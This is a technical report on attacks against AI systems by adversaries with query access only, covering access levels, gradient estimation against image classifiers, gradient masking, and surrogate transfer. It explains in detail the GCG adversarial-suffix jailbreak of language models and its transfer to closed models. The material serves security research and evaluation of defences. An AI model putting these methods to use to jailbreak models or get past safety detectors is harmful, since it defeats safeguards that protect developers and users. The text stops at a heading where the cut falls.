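# Attacks on AI systems by adversaries who can query a model but cannot compute its gradients

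## What an attacker can see, know and spend

In a query-only attack, the attacker tries to make an AI system misbehave by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The attacker has no copy of the system and cannot inspect its workings. Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot through a website is in this position, including most people who try to abuse one. Security researchers usually call these black-box attacks, and use "white-box" for attacks where the attacker has the model itself. Many defences rely on this difference. A company that keeps its model on its own servers hopes that outsiders will find it harder to attack than a model anyone can download. How much harder depends on what the outsider can see, what they already know and how many attempts they can make.

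### Models, gradients and detectors

Most of the attacks described below target language models. A language model takes a text, split into short units called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, write this as p(xₛ | x₁ … xₛ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities are calculated from raw scores called logits, and programs often store the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities. The model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training, determine the logits it produces for a given text.

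A gradient gives, for each part of an input, the rate at which some output number would rise or fall if that part changed a little. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute all these rates in one backward pass through the network, and an attacker can use them to choose which changes to try first.

Developers often place a detector beside the model to classify messages as safe or unsafe. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the detector scores each user message and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the user gets a fixed safe reply and the main model never runs; otherwise the message goes through. A harmless message that gets blocked is a false positive, and the share of harmless messages blocked is the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, so a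 developer cannot set it near zero.

Two kinds of attack recur, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by their victim. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, with a prompt that gets the model to produce what the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page that a user asks an assistant to summarise, where hidden instructions divert the model from the summary. A jailbreaker sees the model's reply, but an attacker who injects a prompt may never see it, because it goes to the victim.

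To measure either kind, researchers run the attack on a set of test goals, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another model) decides whether it worked on each one. The attack success rate is the share of goals on which the attack worked within the allowed number of queries. A jailbreak that works across many forbidden requests is called universal.

### The access ladder

A claim that a system resists attack means little without a threat model, a statement of which attacker it resists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) builds the threat model from the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and points out that without one a claim of robustness is often impossible to falsify. For attackers who work by queries, it helps to split capabilities into access and budget.

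Take a library whose chatbot must not give away how detective novels end. A reader wants an ending (the goal), can type messages and read replies (access), has heard that the library filters certain words (knowledge), and may send fifty messages a day (budget). Suppose that the library's detector counts three words and computes

z = −2 + 3 × “ending” + 2 × “murderer” − 0.6 × “please”,

then converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and blocks any message that scores above 0.5. The reader types “Please tell me the ending.” Here z is 0.4, the score is 0.60, and the detector blocks the message. What the reader learns from this single query depends on the rung of access.

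| Rung | What comes back | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | The formula, the score 0.60 and three slopes: +0.72 for “ending”, +0.48 for “murderer”, −0.14 for “please” | Which words to drop or add, and roughly how far each change moves the score |
| Scores | 0.60 | How high the message scored, but not which word was responsible |
| Text | “I'm afraid I can't reveal how the story finishes.” | That the request failed, and probably why |
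| Decision | “Blocked” | That the score lies somewhere above the threshold |
| No reply | Nothing | Nothing |

At the highest level of access, the reader can work out that one more "please" should lower the score to about 0.45, below the threshold, and the detector does return that score for the longer message. The reader can do the whole calculation at home, so the library receives no failed attempts that might alert it.

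An attacker who sees only the model's scores can approximate the same slopes by changing one word at a time. With three words, this takes four queries, one for the original message and one for each variant, instead of a single gradient calculation. Pandya and colleagues put the vocabulary of a typical language model at about 100,000 tokens, and a word-by-word search of that many requires a large number of queries.

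Services also differ in how many scores they return. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, separates services that return a confidence for every possible class from those that return it only for the top few. Language model services vary in the same way, and some also let users adjust how the model picks its tokens, which gives an attacker something else to exploit.

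Text replies are hard to rank against other kinds of feedback. A reply can reveal things that a number cannot, such as the reason for a refusal or part of an answer that the model otherwise withheld, but it gives the attacker no quantity to raise or lower. The attacker can create one by having a second model grade each reply. PAIR, an attack algorithm in which one language model rewrites prompts after each refusal by another, uses this kind of text feedback.

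An attacker who sees only decisions can't tell whether a change has helped unless it crosses the threshold. Suppose a reader asks for the ending and the murderer in one message. With one “please”, the score is 0.92, and with a second it drops to 0.86. A reader who sees scores knows that the second “please” helped, but one who sees only decisions gets “blocked” both times and has no reason to prefer either message.

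The attacker with the least access gets no feedback from the target before the one attempt that counts. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that must evade a victim's scanner its author cannot query. Tan and colleagues call this position “no-box”. Such an attacker can prepare on a surrogate model that they fully control and hope for transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one model also succeeds on another.

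An attacker higher on the ladder has more information but does not always get better results. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong attack to use the confidence score of the top class, with up to 100,000 queries per attempt. It clearly beat the best earlier method for that setting, but an attack that used only the label mostly did better still. Since anyone who receives scores can ignore them, the result suggests that methods for attacking with the top score are immature, and it is no evidence that showing scores is safe.

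### Knowledge and budget

Knowing about a defence is separate from having access to gradients. An attacker who learns from the library's newsletter that the detector counts English words can ask in French, and may succeed on the first message without gradients, scores or much of a budget. Another attacker may download the model that runs the chatbot and compute gradients for a week without ever learning that a detector checks messages before the model receives them.

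Careful threat models list an attacker's access to the model separately from their knowledge of the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) gives its attacker the target model's weights, activations and gradients, and then adds the defence's calibration data and detection thresholds. Pandya and colleagues give their attacker the weights, the details of any surrounding filters and the full text that the model receives. The attacker in *DoubtProbe* (2026) has much less access, and can submit text and observe the final outcome but cannot see the safety classifier's internals. Such an attacker could still have read a description of how the defence works.

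Even an attacker who cannot query a company's model at all can benefit from knowing which public model the company started from before training it further. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks optimised on that public model transferred to the company's model significantly better than jailbreaks optimised on unrelated models.

An attacker can use two resources, queries to the target and computation on their own machines. Suya and colleagues note that queries cost money, run into rate limits and may arouse suspicion. A provider that compares each query with earlier ones (stateful detection) may also ban the account. The provider cannot charge for, limit or monitor computation on the attacker's own machines. If the target model runs on the attacker's hardware inside an encrypted enclave, the attacker can query it without limit, but its weights stay hidden.

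Researchers set very different limits on the attacker. Zhang and colleagues cap the attack at a fixed number of rounds. Nasr and colleagues place no tight limit on computing power, arguing that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. But the difference between ten queries and ten million still matters to someone deciding whether to deploy a filter now, and a success rate reported without its query budget does not show that difference.

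### Why evaluators assume a well-informed attacker

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its design, so that only the key needs to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm stays secret, “even in black-box threat models”.

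They do allow small secrets that the defender can easily replace after a leak and that an attacker cannot extract through queries. Random numbers generated anew for each query meet both conditions. The library's threshold is easy to replace, but an attacker can extract it wherever readers see scores. If the detector blocks a message that scores 0.60 and allows one that scores 0.45, the threshold lies between those scores, and a few more queries narrow the range.

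A test against attackers who don't know about a defence measures how well the defence handles past attacks. Carlini and colleagues consider success in such a test a bare minimum and ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the specific defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues applied this standard when they retested twelve published defences.

Evaluations can assume that an attacker knows more than is realistic. Pandya and colleagues concede that an attacker often would not know the full text given to the model, and Carlini and colleagues accept that a study of one spam filter, whose model outsiders cannot reach, calls for a different evaluation from a worst-case study of a self-driving car. But a company can keep a model's weights secret by guarding its servers, whereas it can no longer rely on a secret design once an employee talks, a paper appears or an attacker guesses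 well. Testing against an attacker who knows the defence but cannot compute gradients is therefore fair for many deployed systems, and it is a harder test than the phrase “black-box” suggests.

### Conflicting labels

The closest thing to an official vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, whose glossary defines query access as the capability to issue queries to a trained model and obtain predictions or generations. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorts attackers mainly by knowledge:

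- A white-box attacker operates with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training).
- A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none. They may have query access, through the interfaces that ordinary users have, but know nothing else about how the developer trained the model.
- Grey-box attackers fall between. They may know the architecture without the parameters, for instance, or the parameters without the training data.

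Under a strict reading of these definitions, someone who downloads an open model whose training data remains private is a grey-box attacker. In most work on jailbreaks, that person would count as white-box. Vassilev and colleagues also place adaptive attacks, in which the evaluator explicitly tracks knowledge of the defences, within their broad white-box definition. This suits a worst-case evaluation, but it poorly describes an attacker who knows a defence thoroughly but sees only “blocked” or “allowed”. Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, use “adaptive” differently, for an attacker who merely adjusts each prompt to the previous reply.

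Recent papers disagree most about how to classify an attacker who sees a model's numerical outputs. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker who receives log-probabilities for the most likely tokens through a service's API, up to 20 tokens in the case it cites. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an attacker who sees logits but neither weights nor gradients. Zhang and colleagues count access to logits as white-box. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box into two settings, one in which the attacker sees logits and one in which the attacker sees only the generated output.

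Other papers also use these labels inconsistently. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack that uses log-probabilities grey-box, whereas *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) lets a black-box attacker query a detector's score. Papers also differ in how they classify attacks that use surrogate models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, allows black-box attackers to use surrogates alongside their queries, while Tan and colleagues call attacks that rely on a surrogate alone no-box.

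The disagreement has practical effects. An attack that needs log-probabilities cannot run directly against a service that returns only text, even if its inventors call it black-box. A defence that withstood text-only attackers has not been tested against attackers who can see how a score changes between queries.

In this report, gradient access (white-box) means the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how its output changes with its input. Query access means the attacker can submit inputs and observe some output, but nothing inside the model. Grey-box means any access between these two, and the term always appears with a description of which outputs the attacker sees. Those outputs may be score feedback (numbers such as probabilities, log-probabilities or a classifier's confidence), text feedback (only the written reply) or decision feedback (only a label such as blocked or allowed).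 An attack is adaptive if the attacker designed or tuned it against the defence under test, whatever their access.

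## Image classifiers: estimating a gradient from queries

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as “cat”, often with a probability for each label it can assign. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, three for every pixel (red, green and blue), and an attacker can raise or lower any of them slightly. Words can't be adjusted this way, because no word lies a thousandth of the way from “ending” to “murderer”. Images are therefore the simplest setting for showing how an attacker without the weights can still approximate a gradient.

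The attacker usually wants an adversarial example, a picture that looks almost unchanged to a person but gets a different label. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker chooses the new label in advance. Targeted attacks are harder and take more queries.

### Measuring a slope with two queries

A toy classifier takes pictures with only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes z = 4x₁ − 2x₂, converts z into a cat score f = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and labels the picture “cat” if the score is above 0.5 and “dog” otherwise. The attacker sees the scores but doesn't know the formulas. Their picture, (0.5, 0.6), scores 0.690, and they want it labeled “dog”.

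To find out how the score depends on x₁, the attacker can raise x₁ by a small amount h in one query and lower it by h in another. A Taylor series, which describes a smooth function near a point by its slope f′ and its higher derivatives, shows why this works:

f(x + h) = f(x) + h f′(x) + (h²/2) f″(x) + (h³/6) f‴(x) + …

f(x − h) = f(x) − h f′(x) + (h²/2) f″(x) − (h³/6) f‴(x) + …

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels f(x) and the f″ terms. Dividing by 2h then gives the two-sided finite difference:

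f′(x) ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

The error is about (h²/6) f‴(x), so halving h cuts it to a quarter. If an attacker compared f(x + h) only with f(x), the error would be about (h/2) f″(x), and halving h would only cut it in half.

With h = 0.1, the two queries for x₁ return 0.7685 and 0.5987, so the estimated slope is 0.1698 / 0.2 = 0.849. The true slope is 0.856, and the one-sided method would have given 0.786. The two queries for x₂ return 0.6457 and 0.7311, so the estimated slope is −0.427, compared with a true slope of −0.428. The attacker now knows to lower x₁ and raise x₂. Moving each by 0.1 lowers the score to 0.550. A second step of the same size, to (0.3, 0.8), lowers it to 0.401, and the label changes to "dog".

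The toy example needs four queries per gradient, two for each input value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) mentions a commercial image filter that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, a single gradient would have cost more than $700.

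### Cheaper and rougher estimates

Before 2017, attackers who could only query a classifier mostly trained a surrogate model on its answers and attacked the surrogate. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) attacked the target directly and limited the number of queries by never estimating a complete gradient. It picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates the slope for each with two queries, changes those values and picks again. It can also search over a coarse 32 by 32 pattern of changes, which it enlarges to cover the whole image, so the attacker has 3,072 numbers to adjust instead of the 268,203 in a 299 by 299 image.

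They tested this on Inception-v3, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 88.9% of 150 pictures within 192,000 slope estimates (384,000 queries) per picture. An attack with gradient access succeeded on every picture, with changes about a third as large. Targeted attacks needed far more queries. In one, the classifier initially recognised a picture of a bagel with 97% confidence, and the attack first changed its label to the chosen target, “grand piano”, after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

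Ilyas and colleagues changed every pixel value at once. Their estimator, which comes from a family of methods called natural evolution strategies, draws a random direction u, a list with one random number for each pixel value, all from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker queries the classifier at x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2σ, approximates the slope along u. Multiplying that slope by u gives a crude estimate of the whole gradient, and averaging over n directions improves it:

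ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) × Σᵢ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

In the toy example, the direction (1.2, 0.5) has a slope of 0.813 and gives the estimate (0.975, 0.406), which has the wrong sign for x₂. The direction (0.3, −1.1) has a slope of 0.727 and gives (0.218, −0.800). Their average, (0.597, −0.197), has both signs right. Averaging works because the random numbers are independent. The slope of x₂ pushes the estimate for x₁ up as often as down, while the slope of x₁ is multiplied by the square of a random number, which averages 1.

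With two pixel values this saves no queries, and in a large image a few dozen directions give a very poor estimate of the gradient. But the attack uses only the sign of each entry in the estimate, which determines whether it moves that pixel value up or down by a fixed distance. A poor estimate still tends to get slightly more than half of the signs right, and when hundreds of thousands of values move together, a slight majority is enough to shift the score.

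Ilyas and colleagues used 50 test images per estimate, in 25 opposite pairs, and allowed no pixel value to change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with randomly chosen labels, and repeated them with less and less feedback:

| What the classifier returns | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
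| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the attacker could see all the classifier's scores, the median attack took about 2% of the 536,406 queries needed to estimate one gradient pixel by pixel on the same classifier. The attack still worked when scores were hidden, but it took more queries: about four times as many when only the top score was visible, and more than 200 times as many when none were.

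When the attacker could see only the top class, they started with a picture of the target class and gradually changed it to resemble the original, keeping the target label on top at each step. This version also worked on Google's commercial image-labelling service, which returned confidence scores on an unexplained scale for a varying list of labels. The researchers produced a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog".

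### Finding a direction from labels alone

With decision feedback, finite differences fail almost everywhere. In the toy example, the label is “cat” whether x₁ goes up or down by 0.1. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score instead. They added slight random noise to the picture 50 times and measured how robust the target label was to it, so each score required 50 queries. This is a large part of why their label-only attack took millions of queries.

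Other attacks look for the decision boundary, where the label changes. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that already has a wrong label, such as random noise. At each step it moves a little in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original picture, then a little towards the original. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the new picture; otherwise it goes back. When too few of the random moves keep the wrong label, it takes smaller steps. The picture gradually comes to look like the original while keeping its wrong label.

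This took an average of 1.2 million queries per picture to converge against an ImageNet classifier. DeepFool, an attack with gradient access, needed 7 ordinary passes through the same network and 37 gradient computations. The final changes were of similar size, so an attacker without gradients could do about as well but needed far more queries. An attacker who only wanted a change that people would not notice could stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the picture was plainly a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

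*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the failed steps, which the Boundary Attack discards. It first finds a point close to the boundary by binary search. In the toy example, suppose the attacker has a picture labelled “dog” at (0.1, 0.8). The point halfway between it and the original, (0.3, 0.7), is also “dog”. The point halfway from there to the original, (0.4, 0.65), is “cat”. A few more halvings bring the search close to the boundary at (0.34, 0.68).

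At this point even a tiny change can flip the label, so labels carry information about direction. The attacker tries B random directions u, each of length 1, and records φ = +1 if the label is the one they want and −1 if not. The estimate is

v = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu) u

where δ is a small distance. Suppose the attacker tries three directions. A step along (−0.8, 0.6) gives “dog”, a step along (0, 1) gives “dog”, and a step along (0.6, 0.8) gives “cat”, so the attacker reverses the third. The average is (−0.467, 0.267). The true direction in which the cat score falls fastest has proportions −2 to 1, and the estimate has −1.75 to 1, from three labels and no scores. The attack then steps in the estimated direction, runs another binary search back towards the original picture and repeats the process. It uses 100 directions in the first round and more in later ones.

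On 224 by 224 ImageNet pictures, untargeted HopSkipJump with 1,000 queries reached a median change of about 6 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value (as a root mean square), compared with about 24 for the Boundary Attack. With 20,000 queries, the median was about half a level for HopSkipJump and just under two for the Boundary Attack. Targeted attacks on pictures of this size still needed tens of thousands of queries to become imperceptible. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright point out that all such methods are weak in one respect, because they must query the model near its boundary. A defender could limit those queries, perhaps through stateful detection, or add an "unknown" label for uncertain pictures.

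Later work reduced the number of queries further. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a targeted label-only attack that does not estimate a gradient. It searches only for a pattern of signs that sets whether each pixel value goes up or down, and it changes all the values by the same amount. It guesses a first pattern by comparing the original with an altered picture of the target class, tests each guess with one query, and improves a successful guess by flipping blocks of signs. On ImageNet it succeeded on 24.6% of pictures within 1,000 queries and 40.2% within 5,000, while HopSkipJump succeeded on 35.5% within 5,000. With thirty example pictures of the target class instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate rose to 77.4%.

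Yuan and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 0.2, four times the earlier limit, so the comparison with the 2.7 million queries of 2018 overstates the progress. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, their attack succeeded 81.0% of the time within 5,000 queries under a much tighter limit of 0.03. An attacker who sees only the predicted label and can make a few thousand queries is therefore a practical threat to an undefended classifier, but is far from certain to get a chosen label on a large image.

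An attacker who does see scores need not estimate a gradient from them either. The Square Attack recolors random square patches of an image and keeps each change that narrows the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested it and ten other attacks on eight classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. It was the most damaging attack on five of the eight. However, it was allowed 60,000 queries and the label-only attacks only 10,000, so the scores may not explain the whole difference. Printing and scanning the altered ballots removed most of the effect, and four of the eight classifiers then read every bubble from the five query-based attacks correctly.

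### Defences that only hide the gradient

Suppose the developer of the toy classifier multiplies z by 100 before computing the score. The attacker's picture now has z = 80, and all four finite-difference queries return exactly 1 at a computer's normal precision, so the estimated gradient is zero. Computing the gradient directly from the weights doesn't help, since it is zero to more than 30 decimal places. But the boundary has not moved, so (0.3, 0.8) still gets the label “dog”, and HopSkipJump would get the same labels as before and find the same direction.

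Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence makes gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. A robust classifier would still label a slightly altered picture correctly. Keeping a model's weights on a server has a similar limitation, because it hides the gradient from outsiders but doesn't correct the model's mistakes.

Defensive distillation, a real defence from 2016, worked much like the multiplication by 100. Its developers trained a second network to copy the probabilities of the first, using a setting that pushed the final scores to almost exactly 0 or 1. The success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but returned to nearly 100% once attackers computed gradients from the logits instead of the final probabilities. Label-only attacks did not need this correction. Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack needed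 only slightly larger changes on a distilled classifier of handwritten digits than on an ordinary one. When HopSkipJump could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, it succeeded on 86% of digits with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000.

Masking was common in published defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. None of the nine came with a mathematical proof of its claimed robustness to attackers with gradient access. Seven relied on designs that spoil the gradient. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions each paper had set.

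One design made the gradient useless by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves this code unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real classifier forwards but used a smooth approximation of the coding step to compute the gradient. The defence's developers had combined it with adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, and had reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%.

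Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was wrong for the next. Averaging gradients over many random choices reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Other defences ran a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit. Similar substitutions worked against those.

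Adversarial training by itself did not mask gradients, and the robustness claimed for it held up. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Attackers who see only the model's labels have also had little success against it. HopSkipJump fooled an adversarially trained digit classifier on only 11% of pictures with 50,000 queries, and *GuidedRay* fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on 5.7% with 5,000 queries.

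Athalye and colleagues used gradient access for all of their attacks, so their results do not show what an outsider could do with queries. The results matter here because attackers with less access had already exposed some of the problem. When the developers of the ones-and-zeros defence tested it, adversarial examples made on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' attack with full access left it at 80%.

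The best attack with gradient access should do at least as well as any gradient-free attack, because anyone with the weights can also run every attack available to an outsider. If a gradient-free attack does better, the gradient attack has probably got stuck. Carlini and colleagues call such a result strong evidence of gradient masking and give it as the most important reason to run gradient-free attacks on a new defence. They recommend comparing results picture by picture as well as on average, because there should be very few pictures on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

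Researchers now routinely check for gradient masking by including an attack that does not use gradients. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing image classifiers, contains three that use gradients and one, the Square Attack, that does not. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that its classifiers were about as accurate against the whole set as against a gradient attack alone, and treats this as a sign that they do not mask gradients. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) uses AutoAttack in the same way. Such a result rules out masking that a ready-made attack can get past, but nobody designed the Square Attack for these particular defences.

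Gradient-free attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues warn that those available in 2019 did badly against randomised models. If the same picture can score differently on each query, the gap between f(x + h) and f(x − h) may be mostly noise. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran into this problem when attacking a defence that classified random points around each picture and took a majority vote. Uncertain labels near the boundary made their binary search unstable, so they had it stop further from the boundary. With only that change, their attack, HopSkipJump, succeeded on 82% of pictures with 2,000 queries.

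## GCG: using an open model's gradients against a closed one

An attacker can compute the attack on a surrogate model instead of estimating the target's gradient, then try the finished attack on the target. This may require only one query to the target per goal.

### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them and kept on its servers. It returned only labels. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the service label them and trained a small network on the answers. They then used this surrogate's gradients to choose further queries. From each picture x they made a new one,

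x′ = x + λ × sign(∇F(x)),

where F(x) is the surrogate's score for the label that the service gave, and λ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Along this direction the surrogate's output changes quickly, so a label there is informative about the target's boundary. Pictures made by adding random noise taught the surrogate nothing useful. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 pictures after six rounds.

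The surrogate classified 67% of standard test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's classifier. Yet when the researchers used the surrogate's gradients to change every pixel value by 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the altered images. With a surrogate that started from 150 standard test digits, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24%. A change of 0.3 is six times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues later set for photographs, but people could still read the digits. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of altered digits after only 800 queries each.

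The method also got around gradient masking. A simple gradient attack failed on a classifier protected by defensive distillation, but succeeded when Papernot and colleagues computed it on a surrogate, which had learned to reproduce the classifier's labels but not its flattened gradients. Adversarial training was a better defense. When the target had been trained on adversarial examples with changes of 0.3, only 1.31% of the surrogate's examples of that size fooled it.

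### Searching for a suffix

Someone attacking a chatbot can download a capable surrogate instead of training one. But the surrogate's gradients are harder to use, because text changes only by whole tokens. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny move towards another token, and that prediction may be wrong for a full replacement. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found it fairly easy to attack a model by adjusting the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. But the adjusted lists usually match no real token, so an attacker can't enter them into a public chatbot, which accepts only text.

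Their method for text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request intact and searches for a suffix, typically 20 tokens long, to add after it. The search needs a number to lower. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the reply opens by agreeing and restating the request. For the library's chatbot, that opening might be “Certainly, here is how the novel ends”. If its tokens are y₁ to y_H, the loss is

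L = −log p(y₁ … y_H | request + suffix).

The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For a three-token opening with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.04 and the loss is 3.22. A swap in the suffix that raises the first probability to 0.4 cuts the loss to 1.83.

The method relies on a model usually continuing a response the way it began. Restating the request in the opening matters because a suffix that asked for a joke instead would also make “Certainly” a likely first word. Even after giving the full opening, the model may refuse in the next sentence.

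Each step of the search has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient for every position in the suffix, and shortlist the 256 tokens at each position that it predicts will lower the loss most.
2. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists and run each altered prompt through the model to get its true loss.
3. Keep the swap with the lowest loss.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about 2 million single-token swaps, so testing all of them would take almost 4,000 times as many runs per step as GCG uses. The gradient only has to produce a decent shortlist, because GCG then tests swaps from it and keeps the best one. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differed mainly in that it chose one position per step and tested swaps only there. GCG made Vicuna, an open chat model, output an exact target string for 88% of the strings tried, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

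In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), who developed PAIR, ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or about 256,000 queries per goal. They sent all of these queries to a model they ran themselves.

### From Vicuna to closed models

To make suffixes that transfer, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and two sizes of Vicuna, and searched for one suffix that lowered the total. They then tested it on closed models with 388 new requests. They also tested a set of four suffixes, some of them made using a second family of open models, and counted a request as a success if any of the four worked.

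| What the attacker added | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Up to four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Trying more suffixes helped a lot on some models but very little on Claude 2. The figures for PaLM-2, a Google model, are inflated because any one of eight replies could count as a success.

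Chao and colleagues found much weaker transfer to GPT-4. Of the GCG prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 57% also worked on GPT-3.5, but only 4% worked on GPT-4 and none on Claude 2. They tested a later version of GPT-4, after Zou and colleagues had warned the companies about the attack, and they optimised each suffix for one goal instead of 25. Their judge was also strict, missing 47% of successful jailbreaks in a check against human annotators. Differences in testing clearly matter, because the teams also got different results on Llama-2, an open model whose gradients both could compute. Suffixes optimised for single requests worked 56% of the time for Zou and colleagues and 2% for Chao and colleagues.

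### Why some suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna was an unusually good surrogate for GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. That training made Vicuna a partial copy of the target, like the surrogate trained on MetaMind's labels.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between similar models, using 20 open models. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and counted two models as similar if their internal activations placed the same prompts close together. They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. When two models were very similar, prompts that worked strongly on one reliably worked on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so low similarity does not rule out transfer.

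In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied what a successful suffix does inside a model. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". Earlier work had shown that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests. If adding a suffix lowers a harmful prompt's measurement along this direction from 5 to 2, the suffix has a push of 3.

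They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models and tested them on requests they weren't made for. Push predicted success better than any other property of the suffix. With the other measured properties at their averages, a suffix with a push one standard deviation above average had about 21 times the odds of working on Qwen and about three times the odds on Llama 3.2. Whether two requests had similar meanings mattered little.

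Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested only one pair of models against each other. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar imbalance with attacks written as conversations. Those developed on other open models did poorly on the largest one tested. An attacker therefore has reason to choose a strong, well-defended surrogate, even though finding a suffix for it takes more work.

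Suffixes can also fit the surrogates too closely. In one run by Zou and colleagues, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates did not rise. An attacker who stops early may get a suffix that works better on the target but worse on the surrogates.

### Better searches: RAILS and Claudini

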